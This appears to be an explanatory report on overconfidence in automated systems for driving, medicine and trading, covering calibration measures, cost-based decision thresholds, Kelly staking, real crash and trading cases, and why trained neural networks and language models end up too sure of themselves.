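# Overconfident automated decisions in driving, medicine and trading: the costliest failures, their causes, and what uncertainty reporting can prevent

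## What does it mean for a machine to be overconfident?

An automated system is overconfident when it is wrong more often, or by more, than its stated or implied certainty allows. On 23 March 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi unit, hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The rear half of the bus had blocked the car's view of the front half. As the bus slowed, the software wrongly determined that the front half was still moving forward and would take the rear half with it, so the car began to brake too late.

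That account is Cruise's own, from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries. The filing contains no confidence score, so an outsider cannot tell whether the software gave the bus a 60% or a 99.9% chance of driving on. The only sign of certainty on record is that the car held off braking as if the bus were sure to keep moving. Few investigators of crashes or trading losses publish such scores, so in most cases outsiders can only infer a system's certainty from its actions.

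### Checking stated confidence against the record

If a system states probabilities, anyone who has the outcomes can check them. A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a weather model that forecasts a 70% chance of rain on a number of days. If the model is calibrated, it should rain on about 70% of them. For systems that sort things into classes, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be right.

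Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so one crash cannot prove that a system was overconfident. Even a well-calibrated system gets about one in ten of its 90% forecasts wrong, and the crash may be one of those cases.

Suppose an image classifier has made 100 predictions and someone sorts them by the confidence attached to each. The numbers here are invented.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Right | Share right | Gap |
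|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 10 points |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 |
| 70% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 5 points |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 20 points |

At 90% the classifier should have made about three mistakes, and it made nine. The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap with each row weighted by its share of the predictions:

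$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl(k_1\,|a_1 - c_1| + k_2\,|a_2 - c_2| + \dots + k_M\,|a_M - c_M|\bigr)$$

Here n is the number of predictions, M is the number of rows (or "bins"), k is the number of predictions in a given bin, a is the share of them that are right, and c is their average stated confidence. For the table, the formula gives 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.10, or ten percentage points. It ignores the direction of the gap, so the 50% row, where the classifier was right more often than its stated confidence, also adds to the error. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 20 points here.

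The ECE depends on where the bin boundaries are set. Merging the three lowest rows gives one bin of 50 predictions with an average confidence of 62%, and 62% of them are right. The gap for these predictions disappears and the ECE drops to 0.08, though no prediction has changed. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that opposite errors inside one bin can hide each other.

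A calibrated system can also look overconfident by chance. If the predictions are independent, it would get 14 or fewer right out of 20 at 80% about one time in five, so the 80% row is weak evidence of overconfidence. It would get 21 or fewer right out of 30 at 90% only about once in 500 tries, which is hard to put down to chance. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients who had the event and 200 who did not for a precise calibration curve of a medical risk model. Fatal crashes and market collapses are much too rare to provide that many cases.

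Checking calibration requires only two facts about each prediction, the model's confidence and whether the prediction was correct, yet developers often omit it. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent families of language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration figures in none. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

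### Why accuracy and ranking do not settle it

Calibration is a different property from accuracy. Pavlovic imagines ten pictures, seven of them cats, and a model that answers "cat" every time with 70% confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, although it never identifies a dog. A model that is accurate but poorly calibrated is more worrying in practice. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on the same images. ResNet was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, probably because of its size and training. LeNet's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

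The Brier score is harder to game with a trick like the cat model's. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The classifier in the table above scores 0.238. It would have scored better, at 0.224, if it had given the same 66 right answers but stated 66% confidence every time.

Discrimination, a third property, is how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones. The common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a score gives three groups of patients correct risks of 2%, 10% and 40%, doubling every figure leaves the AUC unchanged, even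 though every stated risk is now twice the true risk.

Van Calster and colleagues give a real example of two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a test on 2 million British patients, QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. Overestimates affect treatment when they push patients above the decision threshold, the probability above which a system (or a doctor following it) acts. With the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and NICE Framingham would select 206. Someone choosing by AUC alone would have picked NICE Framingham and nearly doubled the number of men treated.

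Overconfidence, in the strict sense, means expressing more certainty than the record supports. NICE Framingham is miscalibrated but not quite overconfident, because where the true risk is 11%, its estimate of 20% is further from certainty. Overconfidence in the strict sense takes three forms.

### Three forms of overconfidence

The easiest form of overconfidence to measure is a probability that is too extreme, or too close to 0 or 1. Medical statisticians look for it with the calibration slope, which compares the spread of the stated risks with the spread that the outcomes support. The target is 1, and a lower slope means that high risks are too high and low risks too low. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. If a model has no other error, a slope of 0.63 means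 that a stated risk of 95% corresponds to an actual risk of about 86%, and a stated 5% to about 14%. This model also overestimated risk in general.

Systems that forecast a quantity, such as tomorrow's price or a bus's position in two seconds, can be overconfident by giving a prediction interval that is too narrow. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value a stated share of the time. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports that, for one common family of forecasting models, nominal 95% intervals may contain the true value only 71% to 87% of the time. The true value then falls outside the interval 13% to 29% of the time, rather than the 5% a user would expect. The intervals are too narrow because the models leave out some sources of error, including uncertainty about the choice of model, which is easy to forget.

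The most quoted example comes from finance. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs explained losses at one of the bank's hedge funds by "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how rare such losses would be if they followed the normal bell curve. A loss of two standard deviations or more should come on one trading day in 44, a loss of five or more on one day in about 14,000 years, and a loss of 25 or more on one day in about 10^135 years. Under a standard heavy-tailed curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), a 25-standard-deviation loss comes about once in 300 years, so the paper is too quick to say that it makes no practical difference if real losses have fatter tails than the bell curve. Several such losses in a row would still be astonishing, and whether the bank's model had the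 wrong width or the wrong shape, its range for an ordinary day was too narrow.

The remaining form is ignored uncertainty, in which the system's design discards signs of uncertainty before the decision. In March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, with a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, later also as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, whatever score came with each one, but the car did not slow in response to them. It was gradually losing speed only because it had planned a right turn.

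Research on newer designs describes a similar gap. *SUPER-AD* (2025) faults current end-to-end driving systems, in which a single network learns to turn sensor data into a driving path, for treating their perception as fully reliable. The paper proposes an alternative, so its criticism deserves some caution. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the problem in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*. They built two systems that passed different amounts of perceptual uncertainty to the route planner, and the one that used this uncertainty handled complex simulated traffic better.

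### Doubt that more data can remove, and doubt that it cannot

Even a well-calibrated system can be uncertain. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from ignorance, so more information can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance and remains however much information the system has. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates the difference with roulette. A player who does not know how a wheel works faces epistemic uncertainty, and can in principle reduce it by learning more about the wheel. Once the player knows the wheel's exact odds, the remaining uncertainty about the next number is aleatoric.

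Outside games of chance, the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less clear. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that one model's noise can be signal to another model that tracks more variables. In most practical systems, then, "irreducible" uncertainty is irreducible only for the model in use. Radioactive decay is an exception, because physical law makes the outcome random and no better model will help.

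Some medical cases remain uncertain because competent doctors disagree about them. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, give the example of a skin lesion that some dermatologists would call malignant and others benign. The usual practice is to treat the majority vote as the truth. In an artificial data set where experts would split 70 to 30 over one group of cases, a standard correction reduced the calibration error against the majority label from 3.25% to 1.11%. But the error against the experts' actual split rose from 6.26% to 9.64%, so a hospital that checked only against the majority label would wrongly think the correction had worked.

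More data of the same kind may not reduce even epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with an example in which a hidden coin toss determines the right answer in situation B but has no effect in situation A, and all the training data come from A. A million more examples from A would provide no information about the coin, but a single example from B would reveal the result. By analogy, a self-driving car may learn very little about ice from more miles on dry roads.

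This problem is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is applied to. Van Calster and colleagues note that a model developed where a disease is common may overestimate risk where the disease is rarer. But the difference in prevalence does not always predict the direction of the error. In Innsbruck, 44% of the patients had coronary disease, compared with 31% in the hospitals that supplied the original data, yet the model still overestimated their risk.

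Calibration measures don't separate the two kinds of doubt, although each calls for a different response. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend that a language model abstain when the question is ambiguous, and look things up or train further when it lacks knowledge.

### Overtrust and software faults

People can trust a machine too much even when its stated confidence is accurate. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. A system that reports 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time is calibrated, but an operator who stops checking it will still miss the 1% of cases it gets wrong. In Tempe, a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB found that she was streaming a television show on her phone, and that she looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The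 records don't show whether she trusted the car or was just bored. In either case, her inattention and the software's handling of uncertainty were separate failures, and fixing one would not have fixed the other.

A software fault is a different kind of failure, in which the program does something its designers did not intend, such as sending the same order twice. This can happen even when all of the system's probabilities are correct. One way to distinguish such a fault from overconfidence is to ask whether an accurate report of uncertainty, passed to the part of the system that acts, would have changed the outcome. It plausibly would have in the Tempe crash, but it would not have prevented a duplicated order.

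The Cruise collision falls between the two. It resembles an ordinary bug in that Cruise attributed it to a software error from a release of 12 January 2023 and sent out a fix two days after the crash. But the error was to treat a guess about the hidden half of a bus as good enough to drive on. If the software had widened its range of possible positions for that half the longer it stayed out of sight, the car would have had a reason to brake sooner. This reading is an inference from the recall filing, whose "Description of the Cause" entry is "NR" (not reported).

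## When does an overconfident error become expensive?

The Cruise car's wrong guess about a bus hurt nobody, but the same mistake about a pedestrian could have killed someone. The damage from an overconfident error depends less on how far the probability is off than on what the system does with it and how bad it is to be wrong in each direction.

### The threshold for acting

Consider a car that must either brake or drive on. It can brake for nothing (a false alarm) or drive on into a real obstacle (a miss). If the probability of an obstacle is p, braking has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm, and driving on has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, braking is the cheaper choice when

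$$p \times C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Solving for p gives the decision threshold:

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of the threshold rule that also counts the costs of correct decisions. If correct decisions cost nothing, the threshold is 0.5 when both mistakes cost the same, and 0.8 when a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, an example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021). The rule requires the true probability, which is unknown. But *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that when a calibrated score is the only information available, the best policy is to apply the same threshold to the score.

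Suppose a needless stop is a loss of 1 and a collision is a loss of 1,000. The car should then brake whenever the risk of a collision if it drives on exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001. If the true risk is 0.01 but the system states 0.0005, the car drives on, with an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Braking would have had an expected loss of 0.99 × 1, or about 1. If the two losses were equal, the threshold would be 0.5, and the car would drive on whether the system stated 0.01 or 0.0005.

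Overstating the risk adds little expected cost. If the true risk is 0.0001 and the system states 0.01, the car brakes at an expected cost of about 1, whereas driving on would have had an expected cost of 0.1. Each such error leads to at most one needless stop, unless another vehicle hits the braking car from behind.

The threshold can also change from one case to the next. Elkan gives the example of a bank that must approve or refuse card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. Suppose the true chance is 10% but the bank's model puts it at 2%. The error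 makes no difference to a $100 payment, which the bank should approve either way, but it leads the bank to approve a $1,000 payment it should refuse, which costs it an average of $66. Hospitals face the same trade-off with alerts, and a measure called net benefit takes it into account when scoring an alert system.

### What an average error hides

In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, Aldous and Bruss (2023) work out the loss from acting on a wrong probability when choosing between two actions. If the true and stated probabilities are on the same side of the threshold, the loss is zero. If they are on opposite sides, the loss is the distance from the true probability to the threshold, multiplied by the stakes, however wrong the stated probability is. For the car, the loss is (0.01 − 0.001) × 1,001, or about 9.

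The expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't account for the threshold at which a decision changes or for the stakes. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) describe a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half. It rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, so the ECE is 0.2, which is very poor. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is 50% or more loses nothing, because corrected forecasts would lead to the same choice every day. This forecaster is underconfident, but an overconfident one who forecast 20% and 80% when the true rates were 40% and 60% would have the same ECE and also cause no loss.

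The braking system is off by 0.0095. If it were off by that much in every situation, its ECE would be about a twentieth of the rain forecaster's. Yet if every situation were like the one above, it would lose 9 units each time. A developer who compared the two systems by average calibration error would choose the braking system, even though it is the more dangerous of the two.

A low ECE does limit the loss from trusting the predictions. Hu and Wu show that this loss is at most twice the ECE when the payoffs lie between 0 and 1. But this limit grows in proportion to the stakes. For a braking system whose outcomes range from 0 to −1,000, an ECE of 0.0095 guarantees only that the average loss is at most 19 units; the actual loss is 9. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) likewise describes the ECE as a loose upper bound on the loss.

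One response is to calibrate the score only around the decision threshold, since errors elsewhere don't change the decision. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that such a score may be "wildly unreliable" at other values. If the consequences of an error change, the threshold moves, and nobody knows whether the score is reliable at the new value. When a car leaves a motorway for a street with a school, the likely harm from a missed hazard changes within a minute or two.

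### When the stake grows with confidence

A braking system only chooses whether to brake, so once its stated risk of a collision is below the braking threshold, further overconfidence does no extra harm. Trading and betting systems also choose how much money to risk, and they usually risk more when their confidence is higher, so any increase in overconfidence can cost money.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how much a gambler should stake when the bets go on indefinitely. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of the capital at even money, a win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. With a true win chance of p, the long-run growth rate per bet is

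$$g(f) = p\,\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\,\ln(1-f)$$

In repeated bets at even odds, a gambler's money grows fastest in the long run when the fraction staked on each bet is f = 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning. This is called the Kelly stake. If the true chance is 0.55, the Kelly stake is 10% of the gambler's money, and each percentage point by which the gambler overestimates the chance adds two percentage points to the stake. The table shows what happens to £1,000 over 100 bets, of which the gambler wins exactly 55.

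| Believed chance | Stake | Growth per bet | £1,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or less | none | 0 | £1,000 |
| 0.55 (correct) | 10% | +0.5% | £1,650 |
| 0.60 | 20% | −0.01% | £986 |
| 0.65 | 30% | −1.6% | £198 |
| 0.75 | 50% | −8.5% | £0.14 |

The gambler has an advantage in every row. Someone who believes the chance of winning is 0.65 is right that the bet is favourable but still loses 80% of the money by staking too much. Someone who believes it is 0.45 is just as far from the truth but doesn't bet, and so misses the growth without losing any money. A moving car can't avoid risk this way, because continuing to drive is itself a bet. Funds that trade with borrowed money (leverage) can stake more than all their capital, so they can over-bet even further.

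Maximising the average outcome can ruin almost every gambler. At a 30% stake, the average capital across many gamblers would rise by 3% a bet, but only because a few very lucky ones would become enormously rich. Kelly shows that staking everything each time gives the highest average but leads to certain ruin if the betting never stops. With a win chance of 0.55, about one gambler in 400 would have any money left after ten bets.

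Aldous and Bruss give an approximation for even-money bets with small stakes. If the gambler's advantage is the true chance of winning minus 0.5, and the error is the believed chance minus the true one, growth per bet is about 2 × (advantage² − error²) for a gambler who places the Kelly stake. Growth turns negative when the gambler overestimates the chance by more than the advantage. Advantages in competitive markets tend to be small, and a trader with an advantage of one percentage point will have negative growth if they overestimate the chance by more than one point.

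The usual protection is to stake a fixed fraction of the amount Kelly's formula gives. If the gambler who puts the chance of winning at 0.65 stakes half the Kelly amount, or 15%, the loss of 1.6% a bet becomes a gain of about 0.4%. A gambler who correctly puts it at 0.55 gives up only a quarter of the growth by staking half. That seems worthwhile for anyone unsure of their own calibration. In preliminary work, Aldous and Bruss found it hard to improve on the full stake, but they assumed errors that average out to zero, and overconfident estimates of an advantage don't. Maclean, Thorp and Ziemba (2024), in *Long-term capital growth*, say the main disadvantage of staking the full Kelly amount is that the bets can be very large.

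Even with smaller stakes, Kelly's formula tends to select overconfident estimates. *JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) had language models forecast 324 Japanese horse races without seeing the odds, then simulated a bet on each model's top pick whenever the formula called for a stake. The formula is most likely to call for one when the model's probability is high compared with the market's, including when the model is wrong. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash forecast races directly, it gave its top picks an average chance of 17.9%, and 22.1% of them won, so it was too cautious overall. On the bets the formula selected, it gave an average chance of 17.5%, but only 7.2% won.

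All nine models in that comparison overestimated their chances on the selected bets. All 29 models in the main experiment lost money on average, but that is weaker evidence of overconfidence because the betting pool keeps about 20% of what people stake. Xie and colleagues capped each stake at 1% of the capital, and the cap applied to 96% of bets in the main experiment, so large stakes do not explain the losses.

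*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) allowed larger bets. It had five language models bet on a simulated season of English Premier League football, with five runs each. Every model lost money on average, and six of the 25 runs lost everything. The models lost mainly because their probabilities were worse than those implied by the bookmakers' odds, and poor control of stakes added to the losses.

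Newly promoted clubs caused particular trouble because the models had little or no recent top-division data on them. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that its apparent advantage on a match involving Burnley, one of those clubs, was implausible, but it ignored that uncertainty and followed its statistical model. In a GPT-5.4 run, by contrast, the model concluded that it could not beat the market and cut its bets to pennies for the rest of the season. The most spectacular loss came from an accident rather than overconfidence. Kimi K2.5 had written a correct staking function but never managed to call it, and one of its runs ended with an unintended bet of 98% of its remaining money.

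### What multiplies the cost

The braking calculation covers one car in one situation. Copying a model to many machines changes how losses are spread over time, as well as their total. Suppose 1,000 machines each make a serious error on 1% of days. If the errors are independent, about ten machines fail on a typical day, and more than 20 hardly ever do. If the machines share a model and the errors have one cause, such as the first snow of the year, all 1,000 fail together on one day in a hundred. The average is ten a day either way. But ambulances, hospital beds and willing buyers of a falling share are limited, so the one bad day can do more damage than a hundred ordinary ones. In a market, each firm that sells also adds to the others' losses by pushing the price down. Real fleets, hospitals and trading firms are somewhere between fully independent and identical. An advantage of copying is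 that a single repair can reach every machine.

A miss does less harm when there is time to correct it. If a person or a backup system caught nine out of ten misses before the collision, the expected loss from a miss would fall from 1,000 to 100 and the threshold for braking would rise to about 0.01. At a true risk of 0.01, the expected loss would then be 1.00 for driving on and 0.99 for braking, so the system's misstatement of the risk would hardly matter. This protection requires seconds or minutes to spare, and the operator in Tempe looked up too late.

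The threshold rule relies on averaging, which works well when gains in some cases can make up for losses in others. Irreversible harm weakens the case for it. A trader who loses half their capital can recover with a 100% gain, which is difficult, but a trader who loses all of it cannot recover. Similarly, good outcomes for other patients cannot help one who has died. When one of the choices is permanent, it is more valuable to defer, which means passing the case to a person or a safer fallback instead of deciding. A surgeon who is unsure about a growth can often repeat the scan in a month, but an overconfident score makes waiting seem unnecessary.

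The last multiplier is slow or missing feedback, which lets an error repeat. Over 300 situations like the one in the braking example, the system's stated risk implies 0.15 collisions, while the true risk implies three. The mismatch would be noticeable, but only after collisions had happened.

In medicine, evidence of an error may never appear. If an alert leads doctors to treat a patient who then recovers, the alert can look like a false alarm in the record, and a patient whom the model wrongly clears may fall ill at another hospital. Fast feedback helps, as Xie and colleagues found when they let models revise their forecasting programs after each race day. In one run, Kimi-K3 lowered the average chance it gave its top picks from 53.9% to 29.3% without changing any of them, and its forecasts improved greatly. But each race day produced only 24 to 36 results, too few to tell a real fault from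 bad luck, and some models made their forecasts worse by reacting to noise.

The three sectors in this report differ on each of these multipliers, and there is also wide variation within each sector.

| | Driving | Clinical prediction | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | One software release can run on a whole fleet | One supplier's score can serve many hospitals | Firms build their own models, but often from similar data and methods |
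| Time to correct | Usually seconds | Minutes for an emergency alert, years for a long-term risk score | Fractions of a second for automated orders, days or weeks for a fund's holdings |
| Reversibility | Repairable damage, or permanent injury and death | From an unneeded test to a missed fatal illness | Later gains can replace lost money, but bankruptcy is hard to undo |
| Feedback | Crashes are obvious but rare, and near misses may go unrecorded | Often slow, and treatment changes the outcome that the model predicted | Prices give quick feedback on ordinary days, but very little on rare collapses |

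Driving combines short reaction times with permanent harm, so a car's bad decision is hard to correct or undo. Clinical prediction often leaves more time, but a hospital may use that time badly if it has no sign that the prediction is wrong. Trading gives quick feedback, but this can mislead, because a long run of ordinary days is poor evidence of what will happen on a day when everyone sells.

### Deaths, clinical harm and money

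Within one decision, only the ratio between the costs matters. Elkan notes that costs can be money, lost time or the severity of an illness, and that multiplying them all by the same number leaves every decision unchanged. The braking threshold is therefore the same whether a needless stop and a collision cost 1 and 1,000 or £50 and £50,000. Choosing the ratio is a value judgement, because someone has to decide how many needless stops are as bad as one collision. Raising that number from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the threshold from about 0.001 to about 0.0001. Aldous and Bruss, in an example about choosing a wedding venue, openly set aside "the difficulty of actually assigning utilities".

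Comparing sectors also requires a judgement about how to weigh different kinds of harm. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, a £10 million trading loss is five times as bad as a crash that kills one person, but the crash is twice as bad if preventing a death is worth £20 million. Governments choose such values when they appraise road schemes, but nobody can determine from records of accidents or losses which value is right.

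Clinical harm is even harder to measure, because it includes months of life lost to a late diagnosis and pain or anxiety from unnecessary treatment. It also matters who bears the harm. Hedge fund investors have usually accepted some risk of loss in return for a possible gain, while a pedestrian has made no such agreement with a company testing a car.

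## Why do trained models end up too sure of themselves?

A trained model's confidence results from its training and can be too high for several reasons. Some come from the arithmetic of a single network, and others from its data or from how engineers connect it to the rest of a system.

### How training pushes probabilities towards certainty

A classifier first computes a raw score for each possible answer. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

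$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here z is a raw score, k is one of the answers and K is the number of answers. Suppose a car's camera network gives "pedestrian" a score of 2, "cyclist" 1 and "road sign" 0. The table shows what happens if all three scores grow in proportion.

| Scores | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Road sign | Log loss if it is a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
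| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.41 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.14 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 0.01 |

The network's answer is "pedestrian" in every row, and only its confidence changes. Training adjusts the network to reduce the log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. With unlimited fresh data, log loss would be lowest when the probabilities were accurate. But training goes over the same examples many times, and a large network can learn to get almost all of them right. After that, training can still reduce the loss by making the scores bigger.

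Suppose a classifier with two possible answers gets every training image right but only 80% of new ones. Raising its confidence from 80% to 99% cuts the average loss on the training images from 0.22 to 0.01. On new images, the same change raises the average loss from 0.50 to 0.93, because the loss on each mistake rises to 4.6. Training reduces only the loss on the training images, so it favors the higher confidence. Trading firms have a related problem when they pick the strategy that did best on past prices.

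Guo and colleagues saw this in a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories. Late in training, its log loss on test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Most of the networks they tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4 to 10 percentage points. On the 100-category photographs, the ECE was 16.5 points for ResNet and 4.9 for LeNet.

Guo and colleagues found that calibration was worse in deeper networks, wider networks and networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Calibration kept improving as the penalty rose past the point of best accuracy, so a developer who tunes for accuracy alone will probably set the penalty too low for good calibration. They say they cannot claim that any of these factors caused the miscalibration.

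Later tests of image classifiers don't support the 2017 expectation that better networks would keep getting more overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. Some of the most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the small filters that older networks slide across an image. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. In one family, increasing the initial training set from 1.3 million to 300 million images had no consistent effect on calibration. Longer training made models more accurate but worse calibrated, as the log-loss explanation predicts.

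*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image models tend to be underconfident on familiar data. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, classified 86.2% of images correctly with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. A hospital or carmaker therefore can't tell from a model's age or accuracy whether it is overconfident, and has to measure its calibration.

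### Certainty far from the training data

All these calibration figures come from images like those in the training set. In a common type of network, confidence can rise as inputs become less like the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero.

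Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there each class's score changes at a steady rate. The gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit, as in the table above, so softmax gives the highest-scoring class a probability that approaches 1. The proof covers almost every starting input, provided no two classes have identical weights in the region.

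The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues also ran tests. A network trained on ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks, averaged 94.9% confidence on test images of those objects. It averaged 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, where all ten answers are wrong, and 82.5% on blurred random noise. Confidence fell, but it should have fallen to about 10%, an equal share for each of the ten answers. The result varied by task, and a network trained on handwritten digits averaged only 46.3% on noise.

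Training the object network on noise images as well, with a penalty for confident answers on them, lowered its confidence on noise to 10%. But its confidence on photographs of other kinds of object stayed at about 76%. Photographs of unfamiliar objects seem to be the harder problem, and a car is more likely to encounter an unusual vehicle than random noise.

Logistic regression, the method behind many clinical risk scores, behaves similarly because its raw score is also linear. A creatinine result (a blood test of kidney function) entered in the wrong unit can be 88 times too large, which could push a patient's estimated risk close to 0% or 100%. A check for impossible values would catch that error, but not an unusual patient whose values are each plausible.

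### When conditions drift

Distribution shift is often milder than random noise, as when a camera lens gets dirty or a hospital buys a new scanner. If a model's confidence fell as much as its accuracy did, users would at least get a warning. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this happens by distorting images in 16 ways, such as blur, at five levels of intensity.

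As the distortion increased, accuracy fell and calibration got worse. For a standard network that sorted images into ten categories, the median ECE across the distorted sets was 0.127, and a quarter of the sets had an ECE of 0.288 or more. Temperature scaling, a correction that divides all the scores by one number chosen on clean images, reduced the median to 0.049. A quarter of the sets still had an ECE of 0.180 or more, so good calibration on clean images doesn't guarantee good calibration on distorted ones.

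They also trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Even with the best method they tried, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right. Because these networks can only choose among the ten classes they were trained on, they misclassify all bacteria from other classes, and low confidence is the only possible sign of the error in their output.

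Newer designs also stay better calibrated when the data shifts. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration decayed more slowly under distortion in designs without convolutions, and that larger models were better calibrated under shift. In some recent model families, the decay was so slow that the team considered the loss of accuracy the bigger practical problem. The models that were best calibrated on clean images were also the best calibrated on a range of shifted sets. This is encouraging, but those sets consisted of distorted photographs, drawings and deliberately difficult images, so the results are only indirect evidence about driving in snow, and even weaker evidence about a market in which other traders react to the model's orders.

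### Labels that hide disagreement

Even on familiar data, a model can learn to be overconfident because of how the data were labeled. If seven in ten dermatologists would call each lesion in a group malignant, a majority vote labels every lesion in the group malignant. A model trained on those labels minimizes its log loss by predicting a 100% probability of malignancy. It would minimize the loss at 70% if the data kept the individual opinions.

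This is why the correction that Tao and colleagues tried on their artificial data moved the network further from the experts' real split. They fitted temperature scaling to the majority labels, and the best divisor was 0.62. Dividing by 0.62 makes every score about 1.6 times as large, so the correction raised the network's confidence.

Real human votes on a set of small photographs gave a similar result. The best divisor was 2.03 when fitted to the majority labels and 3.18 when fitted to the votes. Both corrections lowered confidence, but the one fitted to the majority labels left it too high. The evidence from skin-lesion tests is weaker because the disagreement in them was simulated. The remedy may require only one label per image. In the paper's tests, a label from one randomly chosen person worked as well as the full set of votes, so the damage comes from using the majority label, not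 from having few opinions.

This cause should matter less for models that predict prices, because the market supplies the answer and no panel has to vote on it.

### Language models and agents

A language model assigns a probability to each word (or part of a word) it produces, and it can also write a confidence such as "90% sure" in its text. Users usually see only the text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that one of these measures of confidence can be well calibrated when the other is not.

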